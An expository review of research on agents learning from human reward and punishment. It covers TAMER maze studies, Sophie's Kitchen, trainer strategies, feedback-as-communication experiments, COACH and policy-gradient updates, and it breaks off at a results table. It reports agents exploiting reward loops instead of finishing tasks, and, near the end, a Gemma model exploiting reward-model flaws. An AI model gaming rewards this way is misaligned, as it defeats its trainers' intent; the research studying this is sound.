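VI-TAMER can recalculate every value 40 times per move because the maze has only 30 squares. In a large task, an agent has to choose which values to update, so Knox and Stone built a version that simulates many possible 40-step paths from the agent's current square before each move and updates only the moves along those paths. Nearby squares therefore get far more updates than distant ones.

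The experiment compared three groups at γ = 0.99: VI-TAMER in the continuing maze, the local version in the continuing maze, and the local version in the episodic maze. Sessions now ran for up to ten successes or 450 moves, and 59 trainers remained after exclusions.

In the continuing maze, local updating raised the average number of moves to first reach the goal from 93 to 272, and the median from 70 to 250 (p < 0.0001). Far fewer of the agents with local updating went on to reach the goal ten times, so making the task continuing was evidently not enough to prevent local updating from hurting performance.

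Knox and Stone attribute this to the combination of mostly positive feedback and starting values of zero, which keeps an agent near squares it has already visited. To check this explanation, they fed the recorded signals from four VI-TAMER sessions to both methods and mapped the resulting values. Under local updating, squares far from the agent's path often received no updates, so their values stayed at zero.

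The local agents also made fewer updates per move, typically about 600 in the continuing maze compared with 4,800 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone doubt that this matters much. The agent has four possible moves at each step, so each extra step quadruples the number of paths, and even sixteen times as many updates would extend an exhaustive search by less than two steps.

With local updating, the continuing and episodic mazes produced similar overall results (all p > 0.49). Among agents that completed a perfect run within their first five episodes, 4 of 11 in the continuing maze and 7 of 9 in the episodic maze later went back to a worse route, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suspect that trainers reward more generously after a perfect run. In an episodic task, this makes it more attractive for the agent to delay the end of the episode, which could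 lead it to abandon the better route.

The results in mountain car were more encouraging. Knox and Stone reused the 19 reward models in a continuing version of the task, where the hilltop led back to the start, again with an algorithm that favours nearby positions. Agents did significantly better in this version than in the episodic one at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 up, and at 0.99 the car reached the top 153 steps sooner on average. This is possibly because the models came from people whose cars had already reached the top, so the models included information about reward near the goal, which the local agents in the maze often lacked. Performance still declined above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best setting, 0.7, beat γ = 0 by only 8 steps, which could be due to chance.

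### A pit close to the start

A maze that ends only at the goal favours harsh trainers, because even indiscriminate punishment drives the agent towards the goal. Knox and Stone therefore added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Falling into the pit ended the episode in the episodic version, while in the continuing version both the pit and the goal sent the agent back to the start.

Each of the 59 trainers left after exclusions worked with one of four combinations, all at γ = 0.99, for the full 450 moves. The following counts of agents that reached the goal at least ten times come from working backwards from the published group sizes and p-values:

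| Agent | Continuing task | Episodic task |
|---|---|---|
| VI-TAMER, which updates every square | 11 of 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Local version, which updates mainly nearby squares | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Treating the task as continuing rather than episodic made a large difference for VI-TAMER (p < 0.0001), while the difference for the local version could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between the continuing and episodic versions, but it did not clearly do so for the local agent.

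The most surprising result is that the weaker planner did better in the episodic column (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suggest that it was less likely to find the positive circuits in its trainer's signals. A weaker planner may be more useful when the objective is wrong. However, the finding is fragile because it rests on four successes, and the two agents did not differ significantly in how many episodes they finished or how soon they first reached the goal.

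Only VI-TAMER in the episodic version showed any sign that success was associated with more punishment, and the association was weak (rank correlation −0.43, p = 0.10). This would be expected if indiscriminate punishment had caused some of the earlier successes, because such punishment no longer works when the agent can escape more quickly through a pit.

Knox and Stone drew two recommendations from all six experiments. They advised designers of practical systems to use low discount factors, because large tasks force agents to update selectively and nobody had solved the problems this causes. They also advised researchers to work on far-sighted agents in continuing tasks, since those agents can learn goals as well as routes. The evidence comes from one small maze and one car task, with about 14 to 23 people in most of the later maze groups. Knox and Stone caution that a different interface,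 set of instructions or task might change the results.

### Punishment as a cue to step back

VI-TAMER treats punishment as negative reward, whereas earlier work at the MIT Media Lab gave punishment a separate function. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) studied how people reward and punish a learning agent in a video game, and listed responsiveness to errors as one of three changes that would make a standard learner easier to teach.

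*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes a 2006 study in which 18 people played Sophie's Kitchen, a game where a virtual robot learns to bake a cake. Sophie could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another, and the game had about 10,000 possible states. Players used the mouse to give her feedback from −1 to +1. She learned by Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.75. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with an automatic score of −1. All but one player taught her to bake the cake.

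The players mostly sent positive messages, and Thomaz and colleagues thought Sophie's reaction to negative ones might be part of the reason. Suppose she turns from the shelf to the oven too early and the player sends −1. With her settings, the estimated value of that turn falls from 0 to −0.3. But Sophie is now at the oven and continues from there, so the player sees no effect until she next faces the same choice. A player could easily conclude that she ignores criticism and stop giving it.

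They proposed an undo response, in which Sophie would react to a negative message by reversing her last action if it had a natural opposite. She would turn back, put down what she had picked up, or pick up what she had put down. In the example, she returns to the shelf straight away. The premature turn now has a lower value than the untried actions, so she tries something else. The player sees the criticism take effect within a move or two.

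Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, evaluated this response in the game and concluded that treating positive and negative feedback differently can make learning more efficient and robust. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), applied the idea to both the game and a robot. They argue that a person who gives negative feedback is commenting on both what the agent just did and what it should do next.

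These experiments changed how the agent responds to punishment, so they do not show that players should punish more. The undo response could also help because stepping back after a mistake gives the agent another attempt at the same decision, which would save time even if the estimated values never changed. Sophie can undo only some mistakes, such as picking up the wrong spoon, and can't take the eggs back out of the batter.

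An undo response could even create a new loop for an agent that adds up its rewards. If a player punishes a mistake and then praises its reversal more strongly, the agent gains net reward each time it makes the mistake and undoes it. Sophie's γ of 0.75 makes this less likely, because the praise would have to be at least a third stronger than the punishment for the two moves to be worthwhile.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* redesigns TAMER to accept feedback on what the agent is about to do. The researchers implemented TAMER on Nexi, a humanoid robot that moves on two wheels, to teach it to navigate around people and objects. If a robot can show its intention before it acts, a trainer can punish the intention, and the robot can learn to avoid a disastrous action without ever taking it. An undo response cannot offer this, because it applies only after the agent has acted.

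## How people use reward and punishment, and what they mean by it

In most of the experiments with human trainers, people chose their own mix of reward and punishment, so a designer needs to know what they tend to choose and what they mean by it. A trainer may give a reward as an incentive for an action or as a comment on it, and an agent built to treat rewards as incentives can fail badly when the trainer means them as comments.

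### Which strategies people choose

Loftin and colleagues sorted the sessions in their dog-and-rat task by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback more than half the time after correct actions, and more than half the time after wrong ones. Besides the volunteers, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for eight further studies, with a bonus for anyone whose agent learned at least 90% of the task. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

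| Sessions | Reward-focused | Balanced | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two volunteer studies | 125 (55%) | 93 (41%) | 6 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| First three Mechanical Turk studies | 59 (11%) | 446 (86%) | 4 (1%) | 10 (2%) |
| Last five Mechanical Turk studies | 32 (15%) | 167 (80%) | 3 (1%) | 7 (3%) |

Only 13 of the 955 sessions were punishment-focused, so people almost never use the strategy that needed the fewest signals in simulation. Of the 229 sessions with a one-sided strategy, 216 were reward-focused. If a designer knows only that a trainer is one-sided, the best guess is therefore that the trainer's silence means "wrong". The counts don't help a designer interpret a balanced trainer's silence, which can suggest either "right" or "wrong".

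These are counts of sessions, and one person could contribute several. For the first three Mechanical Turk studies, Loftin and colleagues left out sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task, to exclude workers who did the minimum for their pay. Some of the agents in these studies ignored silence, which made them learn slowly from one-sided trainers, so the filter may have removed more one-sided sessions than balanced ones. The filter can't be the main reason punishment-focused teaching is so rare, because it was nearly as rare in the volunteer studies, which had no such filter.

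### The influence of dog training

The volunteers and the paid workers probably differed so much because many of the volunteers recruited were dog trainers. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The second study had only four participants with no such experience, too few for a proper test.

Many dog trainers punish very little and reward often, either with treats or with a clicker whose sound the dog has learned to associate with a reward. Withholding an expected treat then acts as a mild punishment. Behaviourists, psychologists who study learning from reward and punishment, call adding something unpleasant "positive punishment" and taking away something pleasant "negative punishment". A reward-focused trainer roughly combines positive reward with negative punishment.

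Loftin and colleagues cite a 2004 survey by Hiby, Rooney and Bradshaw for the claim that training dogs with rewards alone has fewer unintended side effects than punishing them. A survey can't easily establish this, because owners may punish more when their dogs already behave badly. Even a controlled experiment with dogs would be weak evidence about which strategy suits a software agent, because the side effects of punishing a dog depend on how an animal reacts to something unpleasant, while the SABL algorithm gives a punishment the same weight as a reward. Findings about dogs can explain why some people avoid punishing an agent, but how punishment affects the agent's learning depends on the algorithm.

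People seem to apply their ideas about real dogs to the cartoon dog they are training. One volunteer, who had trouble timing the feedback, explained that dogs "become afraid and stay away because they are confused".

### Appearance, sound and other influences

If people avoid punishing dogs out of sympathy, they might punish a machine more readily. Loftin and colleagues tested this by changing the picture of the agent while keeping the task the same. Reward-focused sessions made up 14% of the total for a dog, 10% for a robot, 9% for a snake and 12% for a plain arrow. Neither of their comparisons was significant: dog against robot gave p > 0.21, and snake against arrow gave p = 0.10. (The second value looks like an error, since the published counts for the snake and the arrow are so similar that they give a p-value close to 1.)

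The overall test does not support a difference between people who taught the dog and people who taught the robot. Loftin and colleagues still see weak evidence of sympathy, because among people with no experience of dog training, a larger share of those who taught the dog seemed reward-focused. However, a subgroup that appears to show a difference is easy to find after the fact.

In other studies, the dog cried out when the trainer punished it, or the screen showed how much of the task it had learned:

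| Condition | Reward-focused, $0.25 bonus | Reward-focused, $0.75 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dog | 14% of 178 sessions | 10% of 52 |
| Dog that cries out | 24% of 25 | 24% of 46 |
| Progress shown on screen | 8% of 38 | 15% of 48 |

Loftin and colleagues conclude that both the cry and the progress display made trainers more likely to be reward-focused, but their own tests found no significant differences (p = 0.25 and p = 0.35 for the strategies used, and p = 1 for a comparison that took account of dog-training experience). The progress display had no consistent effect, since its share of reward-focused sessions was lower than the plain dog's with the small bonus and higher with the large one. The cry is more likely to have had an effect because its share was 24% in both studies, but each study had only 30 participants, and nobody could check whether their speakers were on. Tripling the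 bonus had little visible effect on the plain dog's trainers, who gave balanced feedback in 85% of sessions with the small bonus and 88% with the large one.

### Changes of strategy and mistakes

Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified the two halves separately to see whether trainers changed strategy. The strategy stayed the same in 85% of sessions in the first study and, by the same calculation, 92% in the second. The most common change, from reward-focused to balanced, occurred in 10 of the first study's 144 sessions (6.9%). Loftin and colleagues had earlier reported this as 15.6%, which is 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused.

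They suggest that once the agent was mostly right, these trainers punished its remaining mistakes to protect what it had learned. This is plausible, but across both studies 12 sessions changed from reward-focused to balanced and 6 changed the other way, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classification also becomes unreliable late in a session. An agent that has learned the task makes few mistakes, so the trainer's response to one or two of them can decide whether the second half counts as balanced.

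Trainers also made mistakes. The volunteers' estimated error rate was 8.5%, compared with 3.4% for the Mechanical Turk workers who taught the dog and the robot. At these rates, an explicit reward multiplies the odds that an action is correct by about 11 for the volunteers and 28 for the workers, and an explicit punishment divides the odds by the same factors. One participant reported pressing the wrong buttons at first. Anyone could see whether the dog had run towards the rat, so error rates are likely to be higher in tasks where the right action is less obvious.

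The true error rates may be higher even here, because Loftin and colleagues could estimate errors only from explicit signals. A reward-focused trainer who mistakes a correct action for a wrong one usually stays silent, so the mistake isn't recorded. Suppose such a trainer has an error rate of 0.1 and the usual silence rates, 0.1 for actions she judges correct and 0.9 for those she judges wrong. If her agent is right nine times in ten, only about 2.4% of her explicit signals would be wrong. If her two silence rates were equal, the share of wrong signals would match her error rate.

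### Why rewards outnumber punishments

A trainer can be balanced in this classification and still give far more rewards than punishments. In the Sophie's Kitchen game, Thomaz and Breazeal found that 69.8% of players' signals were positive. Of 46 people who taught TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car, 45 gave more reward than punishment.

Trainers reward more than they punish partly because agents succeed. A trainer who responds to every action will mostly reward an agent that is mostly right. But success can't be the whole explanation, because 16 of Thomaz and Breazeal's 18 players already gave mostly positive feedback early in training.

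Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people gave rewards in anticipation of good actions, so some rewards may not be responses to past actions. For example, a player might reward Sophie when she turns towards the right bowl, to encourage her to pick it up. A learner that applies feedback to the last action credits the turn, which may do no harm. But if the player sends the reward while Sophie is still holding the wrong spoon, the learner credits that mistake. Anticipatory rewards therefore raise the share of positive signals, even though they don't indicate that the agent's last action was correct.

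A later experiment suggests how much the overall lean towards reward depends on the agent's behaviour. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) showed 39 people every possible move in a small grid exactly once, so the mix of good and bad moves did not depend on an agent's progress. The average response, on a scale from −1 to +1, was −0.03, which was not significantly different from zero.

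### Payment or comment

That experiment was mainly meant to find out what people expect a learner to do with feedback. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the same data, contrasted two possibilities. A teacher might treat a reward as an incentive and expect the learner to seek more of it, or she might treat it as a comment that the last action was correct and expect the learner to work out what she wants.

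In a single decision, teachers give the same feedback whether they mean it as a comment on the action or as a reward for the learner to maximise. The researchers therefore needed a task with many steps, where a teacher who comments on each step can create a positive circuit, a loop of actions that earns the learner a net reward each time it is repeated. A teacher who expected the learner to maximise reward should avoid such a loop, or remove it once the learner starts to exploit it.

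In their task, a virtual dog has to walk from the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid to a house in the top right corner. It should go up the left side and along the top, staying out of the four garden squares. The test was a six-step loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left out of the garden to the start. A teacher who gives feedback on each step rewards the three steps along the path and the step out of the garden, and punishes the two steps down, so the dog gains net reward each time it completes the loop.

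Participants moved a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between:

| People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Single moves by 24 different dogs | The loop earned +1.20 on average |
| 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 71 people created at least one loop |
| 37 | One dog that improved over eight days | The loop earned +0.67 on average, and was positive for 24 people |
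| 41 | One dog that performed perfectly for seven days before the loop | The loop earned +0.19 on average, not significantly above zero |

The people in the first group might not have thought that a dog would put up with punishment to get later rewards, so the researchers asked them whether it would prefer various sequences of feedback to none at all. Of the 39, 35 thought that it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. Judged by their own answers, 36 of the 39 created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat. The experiment with 80 people compared shocks and treats, which might seem like payments, with scolding and praise, which might seem like comments. People used both kinds of feedback in much the same way.

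About 15 of the first 39 people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as expected, but another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path square, even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this state training, and suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. State training is even worse than feedback on individual steps for an agent that adds up its rewards, because the agent can earn a reward on every step by pacing along the path. Most of these teachers understood the goal, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described it beforehand.

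The experiment with seven perfect days gives the weakest support to the idea that people only comment. As the dog kept succeeding, its trainers gave smaller rewards, and the six-step loop no longer clearly earned a net reward. When the dog walked the loop the day after those seven, rewards for correct steps along the path still averaged about 0.43. A dog could therefore have earned a net reward from a shorter loop unless the trainers punished its steps back by a similar amount, but Ho and colleagues did not test shorter loops. The dog also followed a fixed programme and never exploited the rewards, so the trainers had no reason to correct their rewards.

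### When the agent exploits the rewards

The last three experiments removed that limitation by using agents that learned. In each experiment, 180 people taught an agent, 30 for each of six algorithms. Four algorithms maximised reward, and the other two inferred the target behaviour from the feedback. The agent was a dog that sometimes moved at random, a dog that never did, or a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Alex's teachers could only praise him, scold him or do nothing.

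Ho and colleagues first used simulated teachers to check that all six algorithms could learn the task in the time available. All six learned it from a teacher that rewarded only the final step into the house and punished mistakes.

People instead taught both kinds of agent to stay on the path, but those with a reward-maximising agent were much less successful at getting it to finish, as it collected rewards along the path without entering the house. Agents that planned ahead with a map did worse than those that learned by trial and error. This fits Knox and Stone's observation that a weaker planner can do better when the trainer's signals let the agent gain net reward by repeating a loop (a "positive circuit").

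The teachers didn't remove the incentive even when they saw the agent exploit it. They gave reward-maximising agents no less reward for steps along the path than the others. When the dog sometimes moved at random, they gave the planning agents slightly more reward than the trial-and-error ones. This study avoids a weakness of the replayed mountain car feedback, whose trainers never saw the failures their signals would cause. However, the teachers had only ten short days of training, and trainers in Knox and Stone's episodic maze did become harsher when their agents were far-sighted. People may adjust the balance of reward and punishment without finding the change that would break the loop.

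### Comments, or payments to a short-sighted learner

These results show clearly that people don't teach as if the learner will add up all its future rewards. They are weaker evidence that people see feedback as communication. People may instead think of rewards as incentives but imagine a learner that cares only about the next one, and this third explanation fits the results almost as well. Ho and colleagues note that their two models lead to the same behaviour when the discount factor γ is low enough. People's answers about the dog's preferences count against this explanation, but it is easier to agree that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises than to notice that it could earn them by walking in a circle.

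In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of learners. They recruited 791 people and analysed data from 749, each of whom taught three dogs. Each dog stood in a row of four squares with a door at the right-hand end and had to learn to head for the door from every square.

Every dog started next to the door, so a teacher who rewarded it for going home would never see it in the other squares. She had to drive it away from the door first, by rewarding steps to the left or punishing steps to the right, and then reverse her feedback and teach it to come back. A computed optimal teacher needed 11 steps on average. People had up to 40:

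| Learner | Dogs taught successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Treats feedback as a comment, adds up the signals | 30–33% |
| Treats feedback as a comment, averages the signals | 26–27% |

(The ranges cover two groups of teachers, one of which could see in advance how each signal would change the dog's preferences. This made no significant difference to the success rate, though it saved a few steps when the teaching succeeded.)

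Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher who knows everything about the learner can teach all of these agents equally fast. They infer that the differences arose because people expect a learner to respond to the latest signal and not look ahead. But the teacher in the proof can use rewards of any size, while the participants could only choose values between −1 and +1. Some far-sighted dogs may simply have been harder to teach within those limits.

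Surprisingly, the two learners that treat feedback as a comment did much worse than the short-sighted Q-learner. The agents also differed in how quickly they forgot, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the communication theory. The Q-learner gave 90% of the weight to the newest signal. If a teacher had rewarded it many times for going left, one full punishment would lower the value of that move from about 1 to −0.8. The other two learners kept all their old feedback, so after three rewards for going left they needed more than three punishments to bring the total below zero. The task required this kind of reversal, so it heavily favoured learners that forget quickly.

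Chuang and colleagues' percentages exclude 203 of the 2,247 simulated dogs because these dogs learned in fewer than 11 steps, the optimal teacher's average. The researchers attributed these cases to luck, but even perfect teaching would sometimes take fewer steps than its average. They also shuffled the order of each person's feedback for each move, and none of the dogs trained on the shuffled feedback learned the task. This shows that the timing of the feedback was essential, since the same move is wrong at one stage and right at another.

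### Why a comment can teach more than a payment

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give a theoretical reason why feedback from another person should work as communication. They distinguish a reward, a pleasant experience, from the value of an action, which also includes what the action leads to. Opening a jar of honey is not pleasant in itself, but it has value because it leads to honey. They argue that a teacher's praise works best as information about value.

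One of their examples is a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If the student wrote them only for the praise, he would probably go back to his old style when the mentor stops reading his work. If he took the praise as information that this is a good way to write, he has a reason to continue. Similarly, a software agent whose trainer leaves will gradually lose what she taught it if it scores her silence as zero, but can keep it if it treats her earlier feedback as information.

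The distinction also explains why positive circuits arise. If a teacher praises a step because it leads towards the goal, her praise already includes the value of later steps. An agent that treats this praise as a reward and then adds the praise for later steps counts their value twice.

Ho and colleagues use the theory to explain three disappointing lines of research. Psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s tried to use reward and punishment to explain how children learn social behaviour, but the field later moved on to other explanations. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish one another often, but found few cases. Computer scientists built agents that maximise human feedback, but these often unlearned what people had taught them. Each of these results has other possible explanations, so they make the theory attractive but do not test it.

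The evidence about punishment is more direct. *Punishment*, by Sarin and colleagues, summarises four experiments on how people expect punishment to work. Participants expected a punishment that cost the offender nothing to be as effective as a costly one if it communicated something, and in some situations they preferred it. They also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected people to learn more when the message was easier to infer. Ho and colleagues describe related studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed he understood the message.

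These experiments study what people expect punishment to do, and those expectations can be wrong. They still matter when designing a learner, because a trainer who sends −1 as a message won't calculate whether it is large enough to offset the rewards the agent can collect elsewhere.

### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

Trainers who use feedback to comment on an agent's action may also be commenting on its progress. The virtual-dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* measured how much progress affects feedback. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Participants were first told that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round them, and a good dog took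 the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the long way round, so all participants judged the same first step.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step (from −50 to +50) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback on the step was significantly higher for the bad dog than for the other two (p < 0.01 for each comparison). It is less certain that the bad dog's average was positive, since that result only just reached significance in a one-sided test. But the difference between the groups is clear evidence against TAMER and SABL's shared assumption that feedback is fixed.

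The researchers describe three ways a trainer could use such feedback. She could give smaller rewards as the agent adopts a good action, which saves effort. She could give stronger feedback for larger improvements, which shows the agent what matters most. Or she could reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later, once the agent can do better. They call this last approach policy shaping, but it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name by Griffith and colleagues.

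### COACH

All three patterns fit a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the average value of the actions the agent currently takes there. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent almost always takes the worst action, because V is then close to 0, and about −5 when the agent almost always takes the best one, because V is then close to 10. The best action's advantage shrinks as the agent adopts it. If the agent chooses only between the best and worst actions, the best action's advantage is +5 when the agent picks it half the time, +1 at 90% and +0.1 at 99%.

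Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), the algorithm introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, uses the trainer's signal as an estimate of the advantage. A standard actor-critic algorithm has one part that chooses actions (the actor) and another that judges whether they turned out better or worse than expected (the critic). In COACH, the person takes the place of the critic. After each action, the agent changes the parameters θ that control its behaviour by

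Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the feedback, α is the step size and π(s, a) is the probability of the action just taken. The term ∇π is the direction of change that makes this action more likely, so a reward moves the agent in that direction and a punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π makes up for the fact that the agent tries unlikely actions less often.

In COACH, f is zero when the trainer stays silent, so nothing changes. A trainer can therefore stop rewarding an action once the agent has learned it, without risking that the agent will abandon it. In SABL set up for a reward-focused trainer, the same silence would start to count as evidence against the correct action. TAMER can reportedly also unlearn a behaviour when trainers reduce their rewards in this way. However, COACH ignores any information in a one-sided trainer's silence.

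In COACH, adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a situation does not change the average update, because the agent cannot make all actions more likely at once. Reward-only and punishment-only feedback differ only by such a constant, so they produce the same average update, while fully balanced feedback produces one twice as large.

Individual updates still differ greatly. For example, an agent might choose among four equally likely actions, using the softmax function to convert a preference score for each action into a probability. With a step size of 1, a reward raises the probability of the chosen action from 25% to 48%, while a punishment lowers it to 11% and raises each of the others to 30%. If only one action is correct, a reward-only trainer makes a large change on a quarter of the attempts, and a punishment-only trainer makes a small change on three quarters.

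COACH in this basic form doesn't add up future feedback, so its learning rule doesn't favor positive circuits. The version for robots is less clearly protected from them. Because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late and don't comment on every action, it applies each signal to a series of recent actions, with less effect on the older ones. If this series is long, a later reward also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, including a step backwards that let the agent go forwards again. The trainer can choose how far back the feedback reaches, and keeping this period short avoids most of the problem.

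The researchers used this version to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on noisy camera images. They also proved that if the trainer's feedback matches the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

To give such feedback, a trainer has to judge how well the agent currently behaves from its actions alone. People seem able to do this. In the garden task, participants rated the dog's ability each day, and the average correlation between their ratings and its true ability was 0.95 in one experiment and 0.93 in another. They were much less accurate about how much the dog had improved since the day before.

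However, their feedback only partly matches the advantage. An alright dog that takes its usual route is doing neither better nor worse than before, so the advantage of its first step should be about zero, but people gave that step −18.3 on average. They were no harsher on the good dog, even though its behaviour had got worse. After a week of perfect performance in the garden task, people also still rewarded correct steps that by then had almost no advantage. Trainers apparently judge an action against both the agent's past behaviour and the behaviour they want. COACH models only the first standard, and SABL only the second.

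## Neural networks trained on only positive or only negative feedback

Researchers who train neural networks can run a version of the comparison that is missing for human trainers, because they can take one set of labeled examples and delete all the positive or all the negative ones. However, the feedback comes from stored human ratings, a model that predicts such ratings, or a program that checks answers, and usually nobody watches the learner or reacts to its progress. Deleting an example also differs from a trainer's silence, because the example is left out of training and the network has nothing to interpret.

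### How one update moves the probabilities

Like the agent in the COACH example, these networks typically turn a score for each action into a probability with the softmax function. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. After feedback f, which is +1 or −1, the basic policy-gradient update with step size α changes the scores as follows:

chosen action: α × f × (1 − its probability)

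every other action: −α × f × (its own probability)

COACH makes the same update. The next table applies it once, with a step size of 1, to an agent that already has preferences among four actions. (The figures come from direct arithmetic, not from a published study.)

| Feedback | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reward for A | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
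| Punishment for A | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Punishment for D | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Rewarding A takes probability from every alternative, including any that are just as good. Punishing A moves probability to the alternatives, mostly to the one the agent already favored, so B receives about three quarters of what A loses. This helps if the agent's second choice is usually sensible. Punishment can also concentrate the probabilities. Punishing D, which the agent rarely chose anyway, makes the agent more likely to choose A.

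Repeated rewards for A have less and less effect as its probability approaches 1, because the factor (1 − probability) shrinks, whereas repeated punishments make that factor grow. If the same punished example comes up five times in stored data, A's probability falls to 0.2% and B's rises to 93%, even though none of the feedback was about B. Each further punishment lowers A's score by almost a full point, without limit. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so these repeated changes can damage its behaviour elsewhere. An agent that learns from its own fresh attempts is safer, because it soon stops choosing A and so stops being punished for it.

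### Removing bad actions from a reference policy

*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can learn from either positive or negative feedback. It raises the probability of accepted outputs, lowers the probability of rejected ones, and penalises the network for moving away from a reference policy, such as an earlier version of itself. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

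The penalty follows from the goal, which is a policy that weights each of the reference policy's outputs by its chance of being good. Since that chance is one minus the chance of being bad, the same policy can also be described as the reference policy with the bad outputs removed. Learning from rejected outputs therefore requires information about what to keep, which the penalty provides. Learning from accepted outputs doesn't need this addition, because those outputs are examples of what to keep.

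In the four-action example, suppose the reference is the starting policy and the network is repeatedly punished for A. With a penalty weight of 2, A's probability falls to zero and the others settle at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, in their old proportions. With a weight of 4, A keeps a third of the probability. Below 2, the penalty is too weak to stop A's score from falling forever. Abdolmaleki and colleagues likewise derive a weight of one divided by the share of outputs that are bad, though in practice they tune a single value.

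The method could optimise standard mathematical functions from positive feedback alone, negative feedback alone or both. It was then tested on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. In each situation the policy proposed four actions, and a second network, trained alongside it, estimated their values. The best two counted as accepted and the worst two as rejected. The agent could learn from accepted actions, rejected actions or both, and all three versions matched or beat an established method that weights actions by their estimated value. The penalty weight made little difference when the agent learned only from accepted actions, but it had to be above 1 when the agent learned only from rejected ones, because learning could quickly collapse without any penalty.

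This version of negative feedback differs from a punishment-focused trainer's. Two of every four actions counted as rejected, however good they were, so the punishments never stopped. The standard also rose as the agent improved, much as it does when trainers judge an action against the agent's earlier behaviour.

A robot stacking task shows the value of negative labels more dramatically. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had 140,000 recorded attempts of mixed quality and labelled the steps in the first 40,000 as good or bad, using a value estimate learned from all of them:

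| What the network learned from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings | 24 |
| Accepted steps | 27 |
| Accepted steps, plus imitating all recordings | 26 |
| Rejected steps, plus imitating all recordings | 77 |
| Both kinds, plus imitating all recordings | 93 |

The network that scored 77 imitated every recording, good steps included, and learned from the rejected steps which parts of that behaviour to leave out. Its score therefore doesn't come from punishment alone. The researchers also say they built the dataset to make the effect strong, with too few accepted steps to learn the task from and many bad episodes for the rejections to cancel.

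The language test used about 500,000 prompts and Gemma 2B, a small language model with about two billion parameters. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them. Gemma again learned from positive or negative feedback alone, and learned faster from both together. But the version trained on both was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, GPT-4, used as a separate judge, began to prefer that version's replies less often, even though it had been scoring well on the reward model.

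### Training on wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave language models 7,500 maths problems and eight attempts at each. A program checked the final answers. Positive-only training used only the correct attempts, and negative-only training used only the wrong ones. A weighted version used both but counted each reward a tenth as much as each punishment.

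The researchers measured the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts was correct. With one attempt, this is ordinary accuracy, while with 256 it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, which requires varied attempts. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths, on three test sets. PPO is a standard algorithm that learns from both positive and negative feedback.

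| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
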